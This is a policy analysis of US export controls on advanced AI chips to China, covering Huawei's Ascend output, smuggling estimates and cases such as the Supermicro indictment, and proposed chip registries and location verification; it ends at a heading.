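Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, on 29 August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. Chinese state media presented the phone as proof that American sanctions had failed.

The phone shows that the October 2022 controls had not pushed SMIC back to older chips, but it is much weaker evidence that they had spurred SMIC on. The company had been working on this version of its 7 nm process since at least early 2020, and it was selling simpler 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022. SMIC also still depended on American equipment. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could make less than a tenth of the types of advanced machine that a 7 nm factory needs.

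### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei also had a source of dies that did not depend on SMIC. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B dies for shell companies acting on Huawei's behalf, in violation of US export controls. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), by the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, put the number at 2.9 million. Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips* identified the Chinese chip designer Sophgo as the intermediary and reported that the research firm TechInsights had found TSMC dies inside a 910C.

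Two million dies are enough for a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 after packaging losses. At a yield of 20 percent, SMIC would have needed 125,000 wafers to make two million working dies, over six months of its entire 7 nm production at the time. Huawei's 2025 sales are therefore a poor measure of what China could manufacture.

BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Rule, which moved the production of advanced chips to a system of approved designers. The Remote Access Rule, in force since 19 November 2026, mainly concerns rented computing power, but it also tightened that system. Foundries and the companies that package and test chips now need a licence to transfer certain advanced AI chips anywhere in the world unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized".

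A designer can count as authorized only if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that BIS trusts. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warned that designers based elsewhere, including in Israel, would face immediate disruption unless BIS had already approved them. The rule also gives foundries fewer ways to show that a chip falls outside the controls. The National Law Review said these provisions close one of three routes to advanced compute, in which a Chinese company designs its own chip and has it made abroad.

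The provisions came late. SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that Huawei would use up its TSMC dies within nine months. CSIS also warned that an approved designer might secretly place orders for Huawei, which a list of approved names cannot prevent. The provisions also do not limit what SMIC makes for Huawei inside China, where most future Ascend chips will have to be made.

### How many Ascends Huawei can make

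Forecasts for 2026 differed widely. SemiAnalysis thought that SMIC's manufacturing capacity would no longer limit Huawei's production of Ascend chips, but that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would. It estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and thought a large increase in Ascend production would need at most 20,000. Unless smugglers or Chinese memory makers made up the HBM shortage, it expected output to fall from 805,000 Ascends in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026.

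Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, The Japan Times reported. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* put the total for all Ascend chips at 1.6 million dies, up from as many as one million. The die totals include existing stock, according to a copy of the report published by IEEE ComSoc. All three outlets relayed the same account, from people who spoke to Bloomberg.

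The best figures for what happened next come from the market research firm IDC. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reported IDC's market-share figures for the first half of 2026, and Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026) gave the chip counts.

| Source | Period | Huawei's output or shipments |
|---|---|---|
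| Mizuho | 2025 | More than 700,000 Ascend 910-series chips |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000 Ascends |
| Bloomberg's sources | 2025 | Up to 1 million dies |
| SemiAnalysis | 2026 | About 300,000 Ascends without new HBM supplies |
| Bloomberg's sources | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million dies, including those for 600,000 910Cs |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 572,000 AI accelerators shipped |

Huawei shipped nearly twice as many chips in six months as SemiAnalysis had expected it to make in the whole year. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the shipped chips may have come from existing stock and IDC's total may include models with less memory. But SemiAnalysis's low case clearly did not happen.

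It is unclear who makes the memory for Huawei's Ascend 950 series, which went on sale in 2026. Huawei designed the HBM itself but has not named the manufacturer. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, published on 25 November, found no Chinese company able to make HBM in volume. The closest is CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary working memory. Its yield on HBM3E, a recent generation, was 20 to 30 percent, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and its samples performed more like the previous generation. CXMT planned limited production by the end of 2026 and an expansion in 2027.

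CXMT should have little trouble paying for this. It made a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss in the same period of 2025.

Huawei was still short of chips in late 2026. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reported in September that Huawei had raised the price of its newest Ascend by 60 percent, citing tight supplies of components. SemiAnalysis seems to have been right that HBM was a serious constraint but wrong about how much it would limit production.

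### Ascend and Nvidia compared

The Ascend 950DT, due at the end of 2026, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, according to OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'*:

TPP = 1,000 × 8 = 8,000

The table sets it beside the 910C and two Nvidia chips. The figures come from published specifications, and independent tests could give different results.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
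|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8.0 |

Nvidia's B300, a late Blackwell chip, has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, and twice its memory bandwidth. The 950DT also has a lower TPP than Huawei's 910C, which benefited from TSMC's dies. But the 950DT has faster memory than the 910C, so it is better suited to running trained models than its TPP suggests.

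Huawei says each new generation will roughly double the computing power of the last. The Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, would then have a TPP of around 16,000, about the same as the H100 that Nvidia introduced in 2022. On this measure Huawei is more than four years behind, so the CNAS forecast has held up well so far.

The difference in total output is larger still. If Huawei had turned all 1.6 million dies in its 2026 plan into 910Cs without losing any in packaging, the resulting 800,000 chips would have the processing power of about 650,000 H100s, or 190,000 B300s. Egan and Sanders used an estimate of two million for Nvidia's sales of the H200 alone, a chip Nvidia had already replaced. Huawei's best case for the year comes to about a third of that in processing power.

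Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips together. It says its networking technology will soon support clusters of up to 100,000 Ascends. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Their combined TPP would equal that of about 81,000 H100s, less than half of what xAI had in a single cluster in early 2025.

DeepSeek wants those chips for running its models, but training on Ascends has been more difficult. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had tried to train the successor to its R1 model on Ascends after encouragement from Chinese officials. After persistent technical problems, it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the model. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, so that is presumably the model in question, though the newspaper did not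 use that name.

The report relies on anonymous sources, but other accounts are consistent with it. CSIS's sources said that DeepSeek had earlier judged that Huawei's software was years away from being a workable alternative to CUDA. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still trained largely on Nvidia chips.

### Beijing's purchasing rules

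The Chinese government began pushing buyers towards domestic technology well before October 2022. By 2020 it had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to replace all foreign technology within three years. In November 2025, Reuters reported that officials had banned foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money and told some unfinished projects to remove chips already installed. Local governments also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use domestic chips.

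Chinese suppliers' share of the market rose from 41 percent in 2025 to about 64 percent in the first half of 2026, according to HK01's *瑞銀看高本土算力生態 料2028年國產AI晶片市佔88% 出貨增六倍*. The article also reported that the Swiss bank UBS expected the share to reach 88 percent by 2028.

This may not be the backlash that Wennink and Huang predicted. The United States loosened its limits on Nvidia in January 2026, but Nvidia's shipments to Chinese data centres still fell by 44 percent over the next half-year, to 678,000. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 probably explains much of that fall, though Washington's 2025 ban on the H20 may have hardened that reluctance. The sales figures can't show how much each contributed.

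A rising domestic share is also weak evidence that total supply grew. IDC's figures imply that China received only about 5 percent more AI accelerators in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, so domestic chips mostly replaced foreign ones. China may still have gained processing power, because an Ascend 910C has more than five times the TPP of an H20. But the magazine Caijing found in early 2025 that buyers left many Ascend chips underused because too few models could run on them.

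### Whether the controls sped up self-sufficiency

Chinese toolmakers offer some of the best evidence on the critics' claim. Revenue at the ten largest rose 39 percent in the first half of 2023, after the October 2022 controls, and Beijing was preparing a new $40 billion fund for the chip industry. But the toolmakers were already growing quickly before the controls. Doug Fuller of Copenhagen Business School estimated that Chinese firms' share of their home market for chipmaking equipment rose from 8.5 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in the first ten months of 2022. Most of those sales were tools for making older chips.

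Earlier American measures contributed to this growth. China already had an industrial policy for chips in 2014, but according to CSIS, it began treating self-sufficiency as a top national security priority in 2018, when the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE. YMTC, which makes storage chips, had been preparing for American controls since 2019. Because the industry was already trying to do without American suppliers by 2022, the critics' argument may apply better to the restrictions of 2018–2020 than to those of 2022.

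China has made slow progress on the machines that are hardest to build. 田, in *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」*, reported in September 2026 that a start-up backed by Huawei had built a prototype of an advanced DUV machine, but that analysts thought it was still several years from matching the volume production of ASML, which has sold DUV machines for decades. For EUV, an ASML chief executive has estimated that the export ban will leave China 10 to 15 years behind. This estimate does not serve ASML's commercial interests, because the company would like to sell more to China.

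The controls may have helped Huawei more with software. Developers who can buy all the Nvidia chips they want have little reason to rewrite their programs for Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek has published tools for running calculations and moving data on the Ascend 950, and Exame noted that these would help other developers move their code. Huawei can use that work however slowly its chips improve, and Chinese firms may keep using it even if they regain access to Nvidia's chips.

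## Chip smuggling: the 2023 forecast and the later estimates

Chinese developers' preference for Nvidia's chips gave smugglers a market. Export controls stop Nvidia from shipping restricted chips to China, but a buyer in another country can import the chips lawfully and then send them on. US rules forbid this re-export, which officials call diversion. In October 2023 there was little public evidence of such a trade. Reporters had found vendors in Shenzhen selling small numbers of restricted chips, and a video on Chinese social media showed someone with four H100s. In a working paper for CNAS, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald tried to forecast how large the trade could become.

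### What the forecast said

CNAS guessed that the number of controlled AI chips entering China in 2023 would be in the hundreds, but plausibly in the low thousands. It forecast thousands to tens of thousands a year for later years if people linked to the Chinese state tried to smuggle on a large scale and BIS's funding stayed roughly the same. Fist and Grunewald also ran simulations that repeatedly drew a random value for each uncertain quantity. The results ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. They advised readers to take these mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was plausible.

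They gave three reasons to expect growth:

- The Chinese government, industry and military would want more AI chips as AI systems became more powerful.
- The gap between the chips China could buy legally and those on sale elsewhere would widen.
- The number of controlled chips in the world would rise quickly, which would create more opportunities for diversion. Here they assumed that the AI chip market would grow by about 30 percent a year.

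A longer study by Grunewald and Aird, published three weeks earlier, explains where the numbers came from. It modelled two kinds of smuggling. In one, many shell companies each buy a few chips from distributors. In the other, a handful of working cloud companies buy in bulk and divert most of what they receive. The central assumptions for the cloud companies were that two would operate at a time, that each would buy 8,000 chips a year and divert 80 percent of them, and that about 2 percent would get lost on the way:

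2 × 8,000 × 0.80 × 0.98 ≈ 12,500

The full simulation gave 14,000 smuggled chips for 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 900 to 210,000. It gave 1,500 for the shell companies. Grunewald and Aird then adjusted for factors the models left out, including their sense that large-scale smuggling is harder in practice than it looks. They settled on 5,500 chips in 2025, with an interval of 150 to 200,000, and put the chance of more than 25,000 at about 20 percent.

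In June 2023, Foreign Policy's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* had already reported a much larger number, 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips in China. Grunewald and Aird cited the same range as an estimate of all the A100s in the country, and noted that most had probably arrived legally before October 2022.

### The later estimates

Two years later the evidence was much better. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling by then. One broker had handled an order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, and Singapore had arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. The researchers also found 132 listings for controlled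 chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) put the number of smuggled chips at 169,000 in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. It also reported an estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk, which is included in the table.

| Source | Year covered | Central figure (chips) | Range |
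|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 forecast | Any year with a serious attempt | Thousands to tens of thousands | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands |
| Grunewald and Aird, 2023 forecast | 2025, with a serious attempt | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 |
| CNAS, 2025 estimate | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 |
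| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

Fist and Grunewald were right that smuggling would grow, but their central figure was at least ten times too low. If 10,000 represents the middle of "thousands to tens of thousands", the two estimates for 2024 are 14 and 17 times as high, and Epoch's estimate for 2025 is 28 times as high. The more exact forecast of 5,500 did worse, since Epoch's central figure for 2025 is about 50 times as high. That figure lies above the top of Grunewald and Aird's interval, although part of Epoch's range overlaps with it. All the later central figures fall within the range that CNAS simulated in 2023, but that range runs from hundreds to hundreds of thousands and so rules out very little. The guess for 2023 itself remains unchecked because the later estimates start in 2024.

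The later estimates also depend on one another. Grunewald and Fist produced both the original forecast and the CNAS figure for 2024. ChinaTalk started its 2025 projection from that figure. Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS model and received feedback from Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst. Agreement among the estimates is therefore weaker confirmation than three separate studies would provide. The most independent part of Epoch's work is a database of alleged diversion cases.

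Counting chips also understates the growth, because smugglers switched to more powerful ones. Epoch estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It therefore converts its totals into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. It estimates that smugglers brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

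Epoch's figures imply that China acquired around 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production. Smuggled chips would then make up about 35 percent of the country's total at the central estimate, 19 percent at the low end and 57 percent at the high end. The 2025 CNAS study's median estimate was much lower, at 10 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024. That study covered only 2024, before Blackwell chips reached the market in quantity.

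### How Epoch AI made its estimate

Epoch AI made two separate estimates of the total smuggled into China, one based on chips leaving the lawful supply chain outside China and the other on chips obtained inside China.

It collected allegations of diversion from indictments and news investigations covering 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that computing power: the servers that Supermicro employees allegedly diverted (141,000 H100-equivalents) and chips that appear to be missing from the data centres of a Singaporean company, Megaspeed (111,000).

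Epoch then adjusted the total in both directions. It reduced the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It raised the total because journalists and investigators presumably missed many cases. A simplified version of the calculation, using middle values, shows how this works:

- Epoch assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers were diverted to China. Three-quarters would be about 106,000 H100-equivalents.
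- It assumed that anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips went there. Half would be about 55,000.
- The remaining cases come to about 30,000, for a total of 191,000.
- Epoch took reports to be about 80 percent accurate overall, which lowers the total to 153,000.
- It assumed that the known cases represent about a quarter of all diversion. Dividing 153,000 by 0.25 gives about 610,000.

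Epoch's full simulation gave a somewhat lower median of 530,000, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of that width comes from the detection rate in the last step. Epoch's main text gives a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent for it, while a note gives 10 to 60 percent. In the simplified calculation, a rate of 10 percent produces a total of 1.5 million and a rate of 80 percent produces 190,000, a range that covers almost all of Epoch's interval for the total. No one has measured the true rate. Epoch based its choice partly on estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argued that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. That argument reasonably supports a rate well above zero, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 15 and 50 percent.

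In its resale-based estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. Its 90 percent interval for the number of sellers was 38 to 150 in 2024, based on the CNAS model, and 20 to 200 in 2025. It assumed that a typical seller moved about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Because some companies import chips without a broker, Epoch raised the result, assuming that brokers handled about 82 percent of the trade. This method gave 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

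Epoch combined the two estimates by repeatedly taking one simulated value from each and averaging them, giving more weight to diversion because its evidence includes specific quantities from court documents. Averaging makes extreme results rarer because the two values are seldom both very low. The combined interval therefore starts at 290,000, above the lower end of either estimate alone.

This extra precision is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. But the estimates share some evidence. Five cases appear on both lists, and Epoch acknowledges that some of the same chips probably do too. The published interval may therefore be too narrow, particularly at the low end. For example, the simplified diversion calculation falls from 610,000 to about 430,000 without the missing Megaspeed chips.

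### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert servers made by Supermicro, an American company that builds machines around Nvidia's chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board, Chang managed its Taiwan business, and Sun was a contractor whom authorities called a "fixer".

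According to the indictment, as summarised in iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. The defendants and several brokers allegedly arranged for the company to send many of them on to customers in China, with false paperwork naming it as the final user. Prosecutors also said the group set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive Supermicro's compliance inspectors. The Wire China calculated in *Inside Job* (2026) that this one customer provided a twentieth of Supermicro's revenue over the period.

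The $2.5 billion is the value of what the company bought, and the value of what reached China may be quite different. The indictment explicitly says that about $510 million of servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. It also says that the company had no capacity to store or use such large quantities, and that the defendants diverted most of the servers they had the company order. Epoch took "most" to mean at least half, so its model starts at $1.25 billion.

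Epoch estimated that the full $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. At the same average price, $510 million would buy about 16,000. Even this smaller number, shipped in a few weeks, is more than Grunewald and Aird had expected to be smuggled in all of 2025.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which said that its current senior leaders had known nothing of the scheme and that it was cooperating with investigators. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not prove the case against Liaw or Chang, or establish how much of the $2.5 billion went to China.

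### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Its customers include Chinese firms such as Alibaba, which could lawfully use chips there. Suspicions about the company rest on a gap between its reported imports and the equipment found at its sites. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's own check of the sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch treated the other 50,000 as possibly diverted.

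Chips missing from an inventory could have gone to China, but they could also be in storage, in transit or at a site the check did not cover. Epoch's range of zero to 50,000 reflects this. The purchases were unusually large for such a young company. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* cited trade records in which a Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment between June 2024 and February 2026. Large purchases would be expected from a smuggler's front, but also from a cloud company with Alibaba as its main customer.

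Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Megaspeed Reacts To Illegal Ops Allegations Amid Ex-Executive's Nvidia Links*, it said that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its operations over the previous six months and found no evidence of violations. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion. However, UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, relaying a November 2026 report by the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, described the US and Singaporean government investigations as ongoing. Megaspeed has since hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation, according to Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor*.

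Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and four days later the administration announced its new rules on remote access to chips (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI*, 2026). Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised its secrets or national security (The Tribune, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*).

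### Smuggling during the H20 ban

The American ban on the H20 from April to July 2025 is a rough test of the claim that smuggling grows when legal chips get worse. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips during the ban, and that one seller reportedly handled almost $400 million of the trade. The newspaper described the B200, a Blackwell chip, as the most sought-after model and widely available.

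Epoch AI converted the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to 15,000 H100-equivalents a month. By Epoch's figures, China had legally imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents as H20s before the ban. If those sales took about 15 months, they also averaged about 15,000 a month. Smugglers may have supplied roughly as much processing power a month as the legal trade they temporarily replaced.

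It is harder to say how much of this smuggling the ban caused. B200s were just becoming widely available at the time, and Chinese buyers would have wanted them even with the H20 on sale, since a B200 has about 15 times the H20's processing power. The $510 million of Supermicro servers in the indictment also falls within these months. Epoch could not tell how much of that amount is also counted in the Financial Times' $1 billion.

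Epoch's model cannot settle the question either. For the months of the ban, Epoch raised the maximum number of chips it thought one seller could move, to allow for the $400 million seller. A surge in the model's resale estimate is therefore partly a result of that assumption. When Washington lifted the ban in July, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall at first. Beijing then discouraged purchases of the H20, and Epoch found it unclear whether smuggling recovered.

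Some trade continued. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, published in July 2026 by the research non-profit C4ADS, found that Chinese universities and research institutes paid about $1.7 million for at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The number is small, and the purchases included A100s, which might have been in China since before the controls. The true figure may be higher, because C4ADS found that buyers often hid restricted Nvidia chips inside large orders covering many products and vendors, making them harder for American regulators to detect. Selling export-controlled chips within China is not illegal.

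Epoch's estimate ends in December 2025. Epoch thought that looser American limits and the disruption of several large smuggling operations might reduce the flow in 2026. Prosecutors were still bringing new cases in early October of that year, when they charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, Constantin reported.

### Why the forecast was too low

Grunewald and Aird's biggest mistake was probably their estimate of order size. They expected each cloud company that served as a front to buy about 8,000 chips a year, and assumed that smugglers would avoid orders large enough to make the news. The Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro indictment allegedly bought about 80,000 in two years, five times that rate. But they correctly identified the method, since a customer that buys in bulk and sends most of its servers to China is close to what they described.

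The assumption of 30 percent annual market growth looks much less important. Grunewald and Aird also expected Nvidia to make 5 million advanced chips in 2025, so their central estimate of 5,500 smuggled chips implied a share of about 0.1 percent. Epoch puts smuggled chips at around 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These percentages measure slightly different things, but a gap that large means the forecasters mainly underestimated the smugglers' share of the market. Their upper limit, about 4 percent of production, was much closer to Epoch's estimate.

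Legal supply changed as well. Grunewald and Aird finished their study while Chinese companies could still legally buy the A800 and H800, and they guessed that almost no A100s and H100s would be smuggled if Nvidia could supply enough of the legal chips. BIS restricted the A800 and H800 less than two weeks later. The CNAS paper came out a week after that decision but still forecast that only thousands to tens of thousands of chips would be smuggled each year.

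Fist and Grunewald also expected large-scale smuggling to become more organised, with support from the Chinese state. They thought independent entrepreneurs ran most of the trade in 2023. In the cases that have become public since, brokers and companies did most of the smuggling. All the diversion cases known to Epoch involved middlemen, and none needed a state-run network to reach a scale that Fist and Grunewald considered unlikely in 2023. Beijing may have tolerated the trade, but commercial demand seems to have been enough to drive it.

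BIS got no large increase in funds, which was one condition of the forecast. According to CNAS, BIS's enforcement budget had been shrinking in real terms and was about $55 million. CNAS estimated that the smugglers in just three reported cases had made $140 million in profit. Fist and Grunewald had proposed a chip registry with random inspections for an agency with a small budget, because checking a small sample of chips would cost much less than investigating every suspicious buyer.

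## Chip registries, inspections and location checks

In 2023 BIS had no reliable list of where exported chips were supposed to be, so it could not check a sample of them. The scheme that Fist and Grunewald designed for CNAS starts by creating that list. Exporters would supply the data as a condition of a licence that BIS would normally grant, and owners would report any chip they resold, lost or destroyed. Inspections would then follow a fixed routine:

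1. Every two weeks, BIS draws chip identification numbers at random from the registry and tells the owners to produce those chips at short notice.
2. Each owner posts the chip to the nearest of about 30 American commercial offices abroad, or an inspector visits the data centre.
3. Staff compare the chip's number with the registry, look for tampering and check that the parcel came from the expected place. They send the chip back within a day or two.
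4. If an owner misses the deadline or a chip fails the check, BIS can investigate everyone who has owned it, search the premises or block further purchases.

The short deadline matters because a smuggled chip would have to leave China again in time, which CNAS assumed would be either impractical or easy to spot. The burden on honest owners would be small, because inspectors would ask for one chip in 2,000, while CNAS estimated that about 100 in every 2,000 data-centre chips (5 percent) fail each year and need replacing anyway.

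### How many chips to inspect

Suppose the registry lists S chips, of which N are missing. A chip drawn at random is present with probability 1 − N/S, and n such chips are all present with probability (1 − N/S)<sup>n</sup>. For inspectors to find at least one missing chip with probability p, that figure must fall to 1 − p. Solving for n gives the CNAS formula:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

CNAS put the stock of exported controlled chips at 1 million in 2023 and wanted a 90 percent chance of noticing that 10,000 had gone:

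n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 229

Reaching that confidence in every six-month period takes about 460 inspections a year, roughly one for every 2,000 chips.

Smuggling on the scale that followed would have been easier to find. Epoch AI's central estimates for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 449,000 smuggled chips. The size of the stock they came from is uncertain, but CNAS used 10 million as a scenario for later years. On that assumption,

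n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0449) ≈ 50

If the stock were 20 million, the answer would be about 100, which is still a tiny number of inspections.

CNAS hoped to hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year. By the same formula, inspectors would have to check about 23,000 chips to notice 100 missing from a stock of 1 million, and about 230,000 to notice 100 missing from a stock of 10 million. The full programme that CNAS costed could check 30,000 a year. Random inspections could have exposed the smuggling of 2024 and 2025, but they could not have confirmed that it had fallen to the level CNAS wanted.

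The formula is also valid only if every missing chip is on the registry, owners cannot influence which chips BIS picks, and nobody can pass off one chip as another. It leaves out chips that smugglers never register. Finding a gap does not recover the chips, either. Grunewald says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that the shell companies smugglers use disappear afterwards. BIS might therefore discover the loss too late to prosecute anyone.

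Still, it looks like the scheme would have caught the biggest known case. The Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro indictment, with about 80,000 chips, would have faced about 40 inspections a year at a rate of one per 2,000 chips. If half its registered chips were missing, an inspector asking to see four at random would have had a 94 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. The dummy servers that allegedly fooled Supermicro's inspectors would have been less likely to fool someone asking for a particular chip by number. A registry would also have helped settle whether any of Megaspeed's chips were missing.

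### Checking what a chip has trained

A registry records where a chip is and who owns it. Shavit also wanted inspectors to find out what the chip had been used for, without seeing the owner's data or models.

During a large training run, each chip holds part of the model's weights in memory. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware occasionally copies that part, at random moments. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash, a short code calculated from the copy that identifies it. The owner must also keep a transcript of every training run, which records the data in order, the settings, and the full weights at intervals.

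Inspectors later collect the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the owner has to supply a transcript that accounts for each one. To test a transcript, the two sides rerun short segments of the training on an isolated cluster they both trust. If the results are close to the recorded weights, the inspectors accept the transcript and can use it to check whether the run broke any rules. Random sampling can expose an owner who hides the logs on some chips, but Shavit's scheme also needs a chip registry to detect whole chips that are hidden.

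The number of inspections follows from much the same reasoning as before. The share of missing chips, N/S, gives way to the share of an owner's chips that a forbidden run would occupy, multiplied by the chance that a chip in the run has logged a snapshot. Shavit assumed one snapshot every ten days on average and a 30-day inspection period, which makes that chance 1 − e<sup>−3</sup>, or 95 percent. A run of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would occupy about 4,030 H100s for a year. For an owner with 100,000 of them,

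inspections per year = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0403 × 0.95) ≈ 59

For a run the size of GPT-3, about 400 times smaller, the same owner would face more than 24,000 inspections a year, so the method suits only the largest runs. Even among those, it can be relied on to catch only runs that reach about twice the permitted size, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP across 10 million chips worldwide. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors for nuclear sites.

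The transcript is the weak point of Shavit's proposal. Researchers had already found ways to fake the evidence that earlier methods used to prove how someone trained a model, and Shavit's method has to withstand a government willing to spend more on forging a transcript than on the original training. He left this as an open problem. He also had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

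### What BIS had to work with

The CNAS registry needed no new science, and a full programme would have cost about $11 million a year, mostly for 33 staff. That was about a fifth of the $57 million increase CNAS requested for BIS. By the paper's figures, BIS's 2023 budget was between $200 million and $240 million, so the full request would have raised it by about a quarter.

CNAS thought a pilot could start for less than $1 million if BIS used some of its existing end-use checks, in which officials verify a buyer or visit goods after delivery. BIS carried out about 1,000 of these checks in 2021 across all the goods it controls, 90% of them after shipment. Five hundred chip inspections would have used about half of those checks, though mailing a chip to an office takes much less work than a site visit.

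Smuggling grew while BIS got no comparable increase in its budget. The Senate has since passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The money would come from a fund financed by export-control penalties. Insiders may well know about schemes that inspectors would miss. But BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of any credible report, which would add to the work of the same small staff.

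### How a location check works

Location verification could replace many physical inspections. The best-known method relies on the fact that many recent AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds has therefore come from no more than 1,000 kilometres away by cable:

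(200 × 10) ÷ 2 = 1,000

A chip in Shanghai could not respond to a server in Malaysia that quickly, however good its connection. A fast response can therefore clear a chip, but a late or missing one is only grounds for suspicion, since network congestion also causes delays. The check also fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key and uses it to respond from a computer near the landmark.

Transformer reported in 2025 that developers had already demonstrated location verification on Nvidia's H100. In July of that year, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore such features.

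### The Chip Security Act

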